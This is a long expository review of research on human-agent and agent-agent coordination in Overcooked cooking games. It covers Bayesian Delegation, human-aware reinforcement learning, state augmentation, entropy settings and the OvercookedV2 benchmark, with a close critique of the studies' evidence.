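Wang and colleagues also compared their method's guesses with people's. They recruited 60 people online and kept the 45 whose answers to two practice questions showed that they understood the task. Each participant made 51 judgements, using a slider to rate how likely it was that, say, the left cook was chopping the lettuce alone. The researchers turned the ratings into probabilities and averaged them over all participants. Of the five agents tested, Bayesian Delegation produced the probabilities that followed these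 averages most closely.

In one scene, a cook carries a chopped tomato to a counter. It could be passing the tomato over for plating or freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, the first explanation is clearly better. The method's starting weights for the two explanations differed from people's first guesses, but its updates brought it to the right answer by the end. An agent with fixed beliefs could not have made that correction.

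The researchers chose β = 1.3 to fit these same judgements, so the match with people is only partly a prediction. However, a single adjustable number gives little room to fit 51 answers. A larger limitation is that the participants only watched and never cooked with an agent. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would find Bayesian Delegation a good partner, or whether it could correctly interpret the actions of someone who was reacting to its moves. Averaging the answers also hides how much people disagreed.

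### The cost of planning

Bayesian Delegation is slow because it has to plan for every allocation whenever the open sub-tasks change. Wang and colleagues report that a simulation with two agents took about three hours on one processor core. In *Resonating Minds*, Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021) reran the published code on the same nine combinations and confirmed that teams needed few game steps, 36.5 on average. The teams finished the whole recipe in 92% of runs and had the most trouble with *Salad* in the two kitchens that let cooks cross to the other side. But an average run took 35 minutes, and each agent needed about 28 seconds to choose a move.

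Pöppel and colleagues then cut back the planning and compared the results with an agent of their own:

| Agent | Game steps | Recipes finished | Seconds per step, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation, up to 100 simulations of 75 steps | 36.5 | 92% | 56 |
| Up to 2 simulations of 10 steps | 51.0 | 86% | 1.3 |
| 1 simulation of 1 step | 77.1 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Pöppel and colleagues' agent, best settings | 60.8 | 89% | 0.02 |
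| The same agent, ignoring its partner's goals | 71.4 | 76% | 0.02 |

Bayesian Delegation with the least planning took longer than the Greedy agents had taken with full planning in the original tests. An agent gains little from inferring its partner's job if it cannot work out what that job involves.

Pöppel and colleagues' agent avoids most of this work because it never calculates who should do what. It guesses its partner's goal with a quick approximation and shifts its own goal toward that guess, by an amount the researchers can adjust. In most kitchens, the best pairs had one cook that was easily influenced and one that was less so, in effect a follower and a leader. The 89% is somewhat inflated, since the researchers tried many settings and picked the best one for each kitchen and recipe. The agents also had the familiar problem of putting objects down and picking them up again, even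 after the researchers added a penalty for it.

People coordinate far faster than 28 seconds a move. Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp (2025), in *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration*, watched pairs of people play a cooking game in real time. In one game, two players reached a narrow corridor at the same moment. One went straight through and the other moved aside without pausing, all in less than two seconds and without speaking. Schröder and colleagues could not tell whether the player had predicted the other's plan or followed a simple habit of movement. They argue that full Bayesian reasoning about other minds soon requires too much computation in a complex setting, and that people rely on quick, good-enough guesses and think harder only when something surprises them.

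These pairs also divided the work in ways that Bayesian Delegation cannot represent. One pair began by making a soup each. After about a minute they saw that they would miss the time limit, and agreed aloud that one would supply the ingredients while the other cut them. Another pair swapped stations for about 30 seconds, then returned to their old arrangement. An agreement like "you do all the cutting" is a standing one about a kind of work, whereas Bayesian Delegation represents only who is doing which of the currently open jobs, and starts again when one of those jobs closes.

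### Limits and later work

Wang and colleagues point out that an agent on a shared sub-task cannot detect when its own part is done. Suppose one cook has to pass a lettuce and a tomato across a barrier for the other to chop. Once the lettuce is on the counter, the first cook could fetch the tomato, but its planner keeps it working on the lettuce. It also cannot prepare for a sub-task that is not yet available, whereas cooks in Overcooked-AI lay out onions for the next soup.

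Wang and colleagues also doubt that the method alone would suit large groups, because the number of possible allocations grows very quickly, reaching almost 9.8 million for ten agents with five open sub-tasks. They expect bigger teams to need simpler and less flexible arrangements, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions. Even pairs sometimes prefer a convention. Two people in Schröder and colleagues' study agreed always to walk counterclockwise, so they didn't have to predict each other at every corner.

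Another simplification is that everyone sees the whole kitchen, so an agent never has to consider that its partner might know something different. Researchers have since studied this problem outside cooking. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built agents that infer from behaviour both what others believe and what they are trying to do, and tested them on avoiding collisions and foraging in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes robots that share out tasks without communicating. The robots did better when they reasoned about one another's reasoning than when they used a simpler version of the same approach or each took the best task for itself.

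Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their silent agents may be unable to resolve conflicts. Talking can help with these, and also with hidden information. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), an agent treats its partner's stated plan as evidence about parts of the environment that the agent cannot see. If the partner says it will make a dish alone, the agent infers that the ingredients and tools for that dish must be within the partner's reach. The agent combines this inference with what it observes the partner doing.

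Agents using Bayesian Delegation learn what their partners are doing only by watching them. They choose the best move for the current job and never act to gain information. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that does act to gain information. The robot knows 30 recipes, many of which start the same way, but not which one its partner is making. If it suspects either oatmeal or a parfait, it might fetch a spoon, which is useful for both. The partner is then likely to reach for either the salt or the sugar, which reveals the dish.

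In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted any. The steering robot added 0.7 steps and Bayesian Delegation added 11.0. Ghose and colleagues attribute the difference to the opening steps, which so many recipes share that a robot that only watches stays unsure of the recipe for too long. In two demonstrations with a real robot, where one of the researchers played the partner, Bayesian Delegation took ten extra steps each time, while the steering robot took one extra step in one demonstration and three in the other.

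This was a hard test for Bayesian Delegation, which Wang and colleagues built for a different problem, in which agents always know the recipe and only have to work out who is doing which part. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt the method to cooks who take turns, which removed shared sub-tasks, and they limited it to looking two actions ahead while their own robot looked four ahead. The result shows that watching can be too slow when the goal itself is unknown, but not that steering would have beaten Bayesian Delegation in the original kitchens.

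A correct guess about a partner helps only if the agent acts on it in time. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that use a language model to choose their jobs. In an open kitchen, both identified the partner's current job correctly nearly 80% of the time. But one started or continued an unsuitable job despite a correct guess at 41% of its decision points, compared with 20% for the other. The better agent dropped its current job and chose again if the partner did something that its Bayesian estimate made very unlikely.

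Bayesian Delegation avoids this problem by reconsidering its allocation at every step, which takes much more computation. Goel and colleagues' agent needed only two or three such interruptions per game in the open kitchen. It also counts the jobs its partner has done, which gives it some of the memory that Bayesian Delegation lacks. However, it recognises only jobs on a fixed list that the researchers wrote by hand, and they have not yet tested it with people. It gained much less in a kitchen where the cooks must pass everything to each other, which Goel and colleagues attribute mainly to the language model's planning.

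## Why do agents trained together do worse with a human partner?

Bayesian Delegation infers what a partner is doing during the game. A trained agent instead forms most of its expectations beforehand, over millions of steps with its training partners. Carroll and colleagues tested how well such an agent plays with a person after training only with programs.

Agents trained by self-play and similar methods had done very well against human experts in Go, Dota and StarCraft without playing against humans in training. People play differently from programs, so these agents faced situations unlike the ones they had learned from. This mismatch, known as distributional shift, normally makes a learned system perform worse. Carroll and colleagues argued that it did little harm in those games because they are competitive, and that it would do much more harm in cooperative tasks.

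### Opponents' mistakes and partners' mistakes

Their argument uses two small games. In both, the agent chooses left or right, then a human also chooses left or right, and the two choices together determine the reward.

The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent gains, the human loses. The agent goes right, expecting to get 3 points after the human's best reply. If the human picks the wrong reply, the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because it expects the human to then choose the best outcome, 8 points. The human makes the wrong move and both get 1 point, the worst outcome in the game.

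The agent's reward is r(a, h) when it plays a and the human replies with h. In the zero-sum game, the agent chooses the a with the highest minₕ r(a, h), so it gets at least that much whatever the human does. In the shared-reward game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner chooses the a with the highest maxₕ r(a, h), which is only an upper limit on what it can get.

An agent that allowed for mistakes might choose differently. If the human errs with probability p, going left is worth 8(1 − p) + p = 8 − 7p points on average. Suppose going right paid 5 points whatever the human did. Going left would then be better only if the human erred less than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. The agent needs a reasonable estimate of p, but practice with a skilled copy of itself will make p look close to zero.

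A partner can also cause trouble without making a mistake. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned, in the card game Hanabi, to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A person who doesn't know this code will misread the hint. Teams of people and agents had done well in Dota and a capture-the-flag game, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that much of that success came from the agents' individual skill.

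### The agents

They compared three agents prepared for partners like themselves with three that used recordings of people:

| Agent | Partner it prepares for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of itself | Reinforcement learning |
| Population-based training | Other agents learning alongside it | Reinforcement learning |
| Joint planner | An ideal partner | Search |
| Imitator | None, as it only copies people | Behaviour cloning |
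| Human-aware agent | The imitator | Reinforcement learning |
| Human-aware planner | The imitator | Search |

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that lead to more reward. All the reinforcement learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm.

Population-based training trained three agents in every possible pairing. After each round, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst. Because the agents were so few, shared one network design, and all learned together, practice with several partners may not have made them much less dependent on any one partner's habits.

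The joint planner finds a near-optimal plan for both cooks and carries out the first step of its own half. It then checks what its partner did and plans again. It always has a plan, even after a surprising move, but each new plan assumes that the partner will do its half perfectly.

The human-aware agent, which the paper labels PPO_BC, treats its partner as part of the kitchen. If π_BC(b | s) is the probability that the imitator takes action b in state s, the agent faces a kitchen that changes according to

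T_BC(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π_BC(b | s) × T(s, a, b, s′).

This turns the two-player problem into a single-player one, where a slow or hesitant partner is part of the environment. In most layouts, the researchers introduced the imitator gradually so that the agent would not leave the work to it. In Cramped Room, the agent trained only in self-play for the first 500,000 steps, and the share of self-play then fell steadily to zero by step 3 million.

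### How to make a proxy human

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a classification problem. The training data are pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it, and a neural network learns to predict the action from the situation. Training lowers the average of −log π(aₜ | sₜ), where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gives to the person's action aₜ in state sₜ. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. To play the game, the network draws an action from its predicted probabilities.

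Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After removing incomplete and very weak games, they had 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly divided each layout's games into two groups and trained a separate imitator on each. One is the imitator in the table above, and the other is the proxy human, which stood in for a person in the tests. Without this division, the human-aware agent would have been tested with the same partner it had trained with.

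Each imitator learned from roughly 15,000 examples, whereas the agents in population-based training each practised for 5 to 11 million steps. Because they had so little data, the researchers described each situation with 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each state. They trained five versions of each imitator and chose one by hand so that the proxy human scored slightly higher than the imitator used for training, as they expected a real person would.

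The imitators sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made any imitator that had stayed in one place for three steps take a random action. Most of the imitators for Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring then scored about as well with a copy of themselves as an average person did. Those for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit scored much lower.

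A proxy human also differs from a person in ways its score may not show. It never learns from its partner, so it plays the last minute of a game the same way it played the first. It also blends different people. If half the players go left at some point and half go right, the network minimizes its training penalty by giving each direction a probability of 0.5. A real player would pick one route and follow it, but the proxy chooses at random again at the next step, based only on the current scene. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, mapped the playing styles in human recordings and found that this kind of proxy covered only some of them.

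Comparisons between agents have another weakness. The proxy human and the training imitator are made by the same method from the same pool of players, so they probably share quirks that people lack. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two are probably closer to each other than either is to a real person. Liang and colleagues chose not to use a proxy human to score agents trained against an imitator, because such agents can exploit the proxy in ways that would not work with people. An imitator can still be a useful training partner. When Liang and colleagues tested agents with 80 real people, an agent trained against an imitator did best of the established methods in the harder of two kitchens.

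Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) still used the 2019 recordings to build proxy humans in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, though they also tested their agents with 73 people. They count more than 700 papers that have studied zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, so flaws in this small set of games could affect many results.

### Results with the proxy human

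Carroll and colleagues had each agent play with the proxy human. For the reinforcement learners, they averaged the results over 100 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their usual partners and far worse with the proxy human. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy human, and the imitator, which only copies people, usually scored between it and the other two.

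Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy human is a weaker cook than a trained agent. To estimate how much, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy human and called its score the "gold standard". Suppose a self-play agent scores 200 with its copy and 100 with the proxy human, while the gold standard is 150. Then 50 of the 100 lost points come from having a weaker partner, and the other 50 from playing badly with that partner. The actual self-play agents fell well short of the gold standard, so the proxy human's lack of skill cannot explain the whole drop. The human-aware agent came closer, and the researchers attribute its remaining shortfall to differences between the imitator it trained with and the proxy human it was tested with.

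In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent and the proxy human outscored a pair of self-play agents. The researchers took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the proxy human's role. If so, the self-play score in that layout is a poor guide to how well a pair could do.

Planning took so much computation that the researchers could test it on only two layouts, and for only 100 steps, and then multiplied the scores by four. The joint planner outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score also fell steeply with the proxy human. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, since the planner planned for a partner that never wasted a step and the proxy human was much slower.

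A planner that knew exactly how the proxy human would act did better than the joint planner. One that used the training imitator as its model did much worse than the planner with exact knowledge, and often scored little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had every agent in this experiment always take its most probable action, so a pair that fell into a loop stayed in it until the end. A roughly correct model of the partner helped the agent that learned by trial and error, but without randomness it was not good enough for the planner.

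### Results with people

The researchers then recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts, in the same order, with one of three agents: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

An analysis of variance across all the layouts gave F(2, 224) = 6.49. F compares the variation between the three agents' averages with the variation among games played with the same agent. If the choice of agent made no difference, F would be around 1, and a value of 6.49 or more would occur in about two of every thousand such studies. In follow-up tests between pairs of agents, corrected for multiple comparisons, the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

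These figures exclude 41 games that the researchers judged uncooperative (15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent). While inspecting the recordings, they found that some participants made little attempt to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these people, who knew their partner was a program, were testing its limits. With these games included, the result was F(2, 250) = 4.10. The paper reports p < .01, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about .02. The advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, while the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = .06).

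The analysis also seems to have treated each game as separate evidence, since 224 is far more than the number of participants. One person's five games are likely similar, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

Peer reviewers raised further doubts in reviews that the conference, NeurIPS (2019), published with the paper. One pointed out that the error bars were clearly separated in only two layouts. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for an average advantage across the five kitchens than for an advantage in any one of them. Another reviewer noted that using a fixed order of layouts may introduce learning effects. Practice is unlikely to explain the differences between agents, because all three groups followed the same order, but it makes the layouts harder to compare.

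Carroll and colleagues suggest why the agent's success varied, though they present this as speculation:

| Layout | Likely reason for the human-aware agent's result |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room, Coordination Ring | The imitator was good and training went well. The agent did better with people than the other two agents did, and better than two people together. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | The same was true in one starting position. In the other, training went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. |
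| Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit | The imitator was a poor model of people, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behaviour. |

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy human. One likely reason is that the imitator resembles the proxy human more than it resembles a person. The researchers also point out that people can adapt. A person can learn what a rigid partner needs and provide it, which raises the self-play agents' scores most because those agents need the most accommodation. The two sets of results are also not quite comparable, because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

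The researchers also used the recorded games to test how well each agent predicted real people, by measuring how much probability its policy gave to the action the person took in each situation. The imitator and the proxy human predicted people fairly well, while the self-play and population-trained agents predicted them badly and often gave high probability to the wrong action. The researchers capped the penalty for any one wrong prediction, which helped these last two agents most, so the true difference was larger than the reported one.

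### What went wrong in the kitchens

The researchers watched the games to see where the agents failed. They describe specific failures but give no counts, and they call their interpretations speculative.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, but people used both. An agent would wait for its human partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

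In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected everyone to go the same way round the counter during a given part of the task. People followed no such rule, and when an agent and a person met head-on, the agent kept walking into the person until the person gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. When carrying a plate to a finished soup, it took the shortest path even if someone stood in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt its route to the person's.

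The failure in Cramped Room came from a small habit. A cook who has just picked up a soup can reach the serving point by going right and then down, or by going down and then right, which takes one more step because the cook has to turn to face the serving point. The self-play and population-trained agents always chose the first route. They kept trying to go that way even when a person standing in the top right corner was blocking them.

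Participants learned to keep out of that corner, and the team's score recovered, although only the person had adapted. The human-aware agent could not benefit from such learning, because the imitator it trained with never adapted to its partner.

### A rival explanation

Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to learn about people to work well with them. They also considered that the human-aware agent may have done better because its training left fewer situations new to it. The imitator it trained with acts more randomly than a self-play agent, which leads to a wider range of situations. If this explanation is right, training with any sufficiently erratic partner might have worked as well as training with an imitation of a person.

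The observed failures fit both accounts. The agent blocked in Cramped Room may have relied on a convention that its partner would leave the corner free, or it may never have encountered a partner standing there during training and so never learned how to respond.

The researchers thought the rival explanation, that the agents met unfamiliar situations, was unlikely, and they gave two pieces of evidence against it. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust than self-play does, yet its agents had the same trouble. This is weak evidence, because three similar agents that learn together may all avoid the same situations. The joint planner is a better test because it can compute a new plan from any situation, so none is unfamiliar to it. Its score still dropped with the proxy human. A planner with an accurate model of the same partner did better, so the joint planner's false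 expectations must have lowered its score. This shows that false expectations can do damage by themselves, but not how much of the trained agents' loss came from them, and the comparison used only two layouts.

A more direct check would be to train an agent with a skilled partner that makes random mistakes but does not imitate people. In a closing comment published by NeurIPS, one reviewer credits the researchers with comparing their method to a similar "noisy optimality" condition in their reply, but does not give the result.

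Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent on arbitrary layouts, which might force even self-play to produce more general ways of coordinating. Whether this works matters in practice because simulated situations are easier to produce than recordings of people. Other researchers have since tested directly whether unfamiliar situations cause the drop in performance.

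## Do failures with strangers show poor coordination or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues could not rule out that their self-play agents did badly with people mainly because people led them into situations they had never practised. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues tested this explanation by pairing agents with unfamiliar trained programs instead of people. They concluded that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap between self-play and cross-play performance in the original kitchens, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, but the second needs more qualification.

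### Three causes of a gap

Uneven training can by itself produce a gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Suppose five of ten training runs learn to make 13 soups and the other five only 6, and a mixed pair works at the pace of its slower member. The average is then 9.5 soups in self-play but about 7.6 in cross-play, although none of the agents has particular trouble with strangers. Gessler and colleagues call this cause suboptimality.

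Another cause is brittleness, which means that an agent plays well in situations it has practised and badly in others, even if the others are no harder. Gessler and colleagues saw this when they played in Cramped Room with the agents from the 2019 study. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent would stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although it could still have carried out every step of the recipe. The remedy is better state coverage, which means training the agent in a wider range of situations.

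Gessler and colleagues consider only the third cause, incompatible conventions, a true coordination problem. They illustrate it with the Cat-Dog game, which Hu and colleagues devised. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also drop out for 1 point.

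Agents that train together use the light and earn 10. But "on" means "cat" in some pairs and "dog" in others, so strangers score 10 or −10 and average zero. If Alice instead gives up some points to show Bob the animal, they earn 7 with any sensible partner in his role. Bob couldn't learn which code a new Alice uses however much he practiced with both light settings, so an agent has to sacrifice some of its self-play score to do well with strangers.

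Gessler and colleagues then changed the game so that strangers still fail but no longer need to agree on anything. In their Button Game, Alice presses one of N buttons, and one of 2N bulbs lights up in front of Bob. If the buttons have numbers a = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the bulb that lights is number

2a + b,

where b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even bulb always means a cat and an odd one a dog, whichever button Alice chose.

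Suppose one Alice always presses button 3, so her Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 in training and learns what those two mean. If an Alice from another run presses button 1, bulb 2 or 3 lights up, and Bob hasn't learned how to respond. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, which did well together but failed with strangers. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw every bulb and got a perfect score with all the Alices from those ten pairs, so the gap in this game comes entirely from poor state coverage.

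### Starting games in the middle

To find out how much of the gap in the kitchens has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues changed the situations in which training games began. Their method, state augmentation, works as follows:

1. Set up ten separate agents.
2. Have every agent play with every other, and save every tenth state of these games in a shared store. A 400-step game adds 40 states.
3. Train each agent in self-play as usual, but start each game from a state drawn at random from the store.
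4. Go back to step 2 with the improved agents, for ten rounds in all.

The agents get no more training steps than ordinary self-play agents, and they never learn while playing with a different agent. An agent might start a game facing a cook who is coming the wrong way round the counter, but from then on a copy of the agent controls that cook.

The table gives the average scores of the ten agents in each condition:

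| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, some pairs of ordinary agents made almost no soup, while no pair of augmented agents failed completely.

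The gap understates the improvement because self-play scores also rose. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores more than doubled, to within 16 points of what ordinary agents had scored with their own partners. The gap is still 71 points because some augmented agents found a faster routine and now score around 300 in self-play. Uneven skill probably explains only part of the remaining gap, because the cross-play average of 198 is slightly below the 200 to 220 that the slower agents score with their own copies.

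### Does this make Overcooked unsuitable?

In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, augmented agents still score about a quarter less with strangers than in self-play. Gessler and colleagues attribute the gap between self-play and play with strangers largely to state coverage, which fits these numbers. But they also write that sufficient coverage can effectively close the gap, which overstates the result in these two layouts.

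Their explanation for Coordination Ring also makes the causes harder to separate. They suggest that the kitchen has two equally good strategies, and that an agent using one ends up in unfamiliar states when its partner uses the other. Two equally good strategies that don't fit together are a convention, so the failure comes from both mismatched conventions and unfamiliar states. State coverage can fix it because everyone sees the whole kitchen, so an agent that has practised in enough situations can see which way its partner is going and adapt. Bob can't do this when he sees a light whose meaning he doesn't know.

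Another weakness is that the extra states came from the same ten agents that later played together in the test, so each had practised in situations its future partners tend to create. This is reasonable for checking whether familiarity is enough to remove the failures, but it doesn't show that an agent would cope with a partner from outside the group. The shared store of states may also have made the agents' habits more similar, even though they never trained together. A stricter test would train two groups with separate stores and pair agents across the groups.

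The size of the original gap also depends on the training settings. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ordinary self-play agents with the same algorithm, PPO, and found much larger gaps:

| Layout | Gap in Gessler and colleagues | Gap in Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 66 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 246 |
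| Forced Coordination | 61 | 190 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 126 |

The two groups used different neural networks, and Kang and colleagues trained for three times as many steps. They also used a smaller entropy coefficient (0.01 instead of 0.04), which sets the size of the bonus agents receive in training for keeping their choice of action random.

Forkel and colleagues found that this one setting has a very large effect. They trained self-play agents in the original kitchens with coefficients of up to 0.50, then had each agent always take its most probable action. As the coefficient rose, the cross-play score approached the self-play score. In some kitchens, cross-play kept improving up to 0.50, whereas the earlier Overcooked studies that they knew of had used at most 0.1.

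They attribute the gap to conventions. They proved that with a large enough coefficient, an idealised form of training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike, so it would not prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog". But agents that act more randomly in training also visit more states, so the kitchen results fit Gessler and colleagues' explanation equally well.

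The same change nearly closed the gap in two-player Hanabi, where players have to convey hidden information. With a coefficient of 0.01, agents scored 24.5 out of 25 in self-play and 15.5 in cross-play. With 0.05, they scored about 24.5 in both. So a gap may have come from incompatible conventions even if it is easy to close.

The biggest limit on the conclusion is that all these strangers are programs trained in the same way, so a small cross-play gap does not guarantee that an agent can work with people. In Cramped Room, the gap was only 2 points, yet the 2019 study's self-play agents kept trying to walk through a person who stood in the top right corner. If all ten training runs learn the same route to the serving point, cross-play cannot reveal that the agents get stuck when someone blocks it.

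Gessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original Overcooked was a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy. Their conclusion is best read as applying to zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, where partners come from separate runs of one training method. As a test of that, the five original layouts mostly measure whether agents are used to a wide range of situations.

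### Why full view and fixed starts weaken the test

In a kitchen with a fixed start and no chance events, an optimal team can follow a script, such as the 13-soup routine for Cramped Room, without seeing the kitchen or each other. A high self-play score in such a kitchen is therefore no evidence that either agent responds to the other. Hiding part of the kitchen would not change this unless something also varied from game to game.

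Even with a fixed start, strangers that follow different scripts will soon get in each other's way. In the original kitchens they can recover without communicating, because each agent sees the whole kitchen and can work out from its current state how both cooks should continue.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, by Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), checked whether trained agents behave as this argument predicts. The researchers trained agents in the five original layouts and 11 from OvercookedV2. They then measured what helped to predict each agent's actions:

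| Question | Original layouts | OvercookedV2 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Does one agent's information help predict the other's action, beyond what the other agent itself knows? | 1 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| Do the agents' actions at the same moment depend on each other, beyond what both can see? | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| Does one agent's past behaviour help predict what the other does next? | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
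| Do agents with memory score significantly higher? | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 |

In the original kitchens, agents' actions fitted together at each moment, but the agents often showed no sign of responding to their partner's earlier actions. Tessera and colleagues link this to rigid conventions about who stands where. In the new kitchens, private information did matter.

The last row is more surprising. Gessler and colleagues gave their agents memory so that they could recall a recipe after losing sight of it, but agents without memory did about as well, possibly because an ingredient left on a counter can serve as a reminder. The agents were trained in self-play with two common algorithms, so these results don't show that memory would be useless with a stranger. Remembering what happened after the last signal could matter a great deal then.

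### What OvercookedV2 changes

Besides limiting the view, OvercookedV2 adds ingredients and recipes. A cook must be near the recipe sign to read it. In the main experiments, agents started in random places, and the recipe could change after each delivery. They lost 20 points for a wrong soup, as many as they earned for a correct one.

The hidden recipe makes more difference than the limited view, which added little difficulty on its own. When Gessler and colleagues restricted the view in the five original layouts, self-play agents scored about as well as earlier agents with a full view, or better.

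A cook that has read the sign can tell its partner the recipe with an arbitrary signal, such as leaving a plate on a particular counter, which only a partner who knows the code can understand. In some layouts, the cook can instead press a button, which loses points but displays the recipe for a few steps. Gessler and colleagues call this grounded communication because the display is correct whatever the cook intended.

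They designed three classes of layout around these possibilities, each with a simpler and a harder version:

| Class | What the cooks can use | What would work with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | Free arbitrary signals, or a button that costs points | Pressing the button, at least until the cooks have agreed on a free signal |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | Arbitrary signals, and a notice when a delivery was correct | Trying a signal, seeing whether the right soup results, and building a code during the game |
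| Demo Cook | Only each other's actions | Putting the right ingredient in the pot, so that the partner can see which soup to make |

Grounded Coordination is a longer version of the Cat-Dog game. The Test-Time layouts require more, because no rule fixed in advance will work with every partner. If a cook puts a plate on the left counter and the wrong soup comes back, both cooks have to take that into account the next time they see a plate there.

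### Four training methods in the new kitchens

Gessler and colleagues tried ordinary self-play, state augmentation, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a group of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues designed for problems like the Cat-Dog game, relabels interchangeable things at random. Here, the researchers swapped the two recipe ingredients, say onion and broccoli, in what an agent sees. They made a separate random choice for each agent at the start of every training game. In symbols, training maximises

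J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ¹(π¹), φ²(π²)) ],

where π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies, φ¹ and φ² are their random relabellings, and J is the expected score.

Suppose two agents start using a plate on the left counter to mean onion soup and a plate on the right to mean broccoli. In half of the games, one agent's "onion" is the other's "broccoli", so the code conveys no information and training doesn't reinforce it. Holding up an onion still works, because each agent recognises the object under its own label.

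However, Other-Play does not eliminate every arbitrary code. Showing the ingredient that is *not* in the soup works equally well under any relabelling, so one training run could settle on that and another on showing an ingredient that is in it. Forkel and colleagues note that Other-Play can have several incompatible best solutions. Researchers also have to know in advance what is interchangeable, which differs from kitchen to kitchen.

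Each cell gives the average self-play score, then the cross-play score:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time, Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time, Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
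| Demo Cook, Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

In the Grounded Coordination and Test-Time layouts, self-play agents scored worse with strangers than if they had stood still. A score of −81 means about four more wrong soups than right ones. Recordings of the games show that this happened because the agents had learned to signal by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter, and strangers who didn't know the signal either stopped working or repeatedly delivered the wrong soup.

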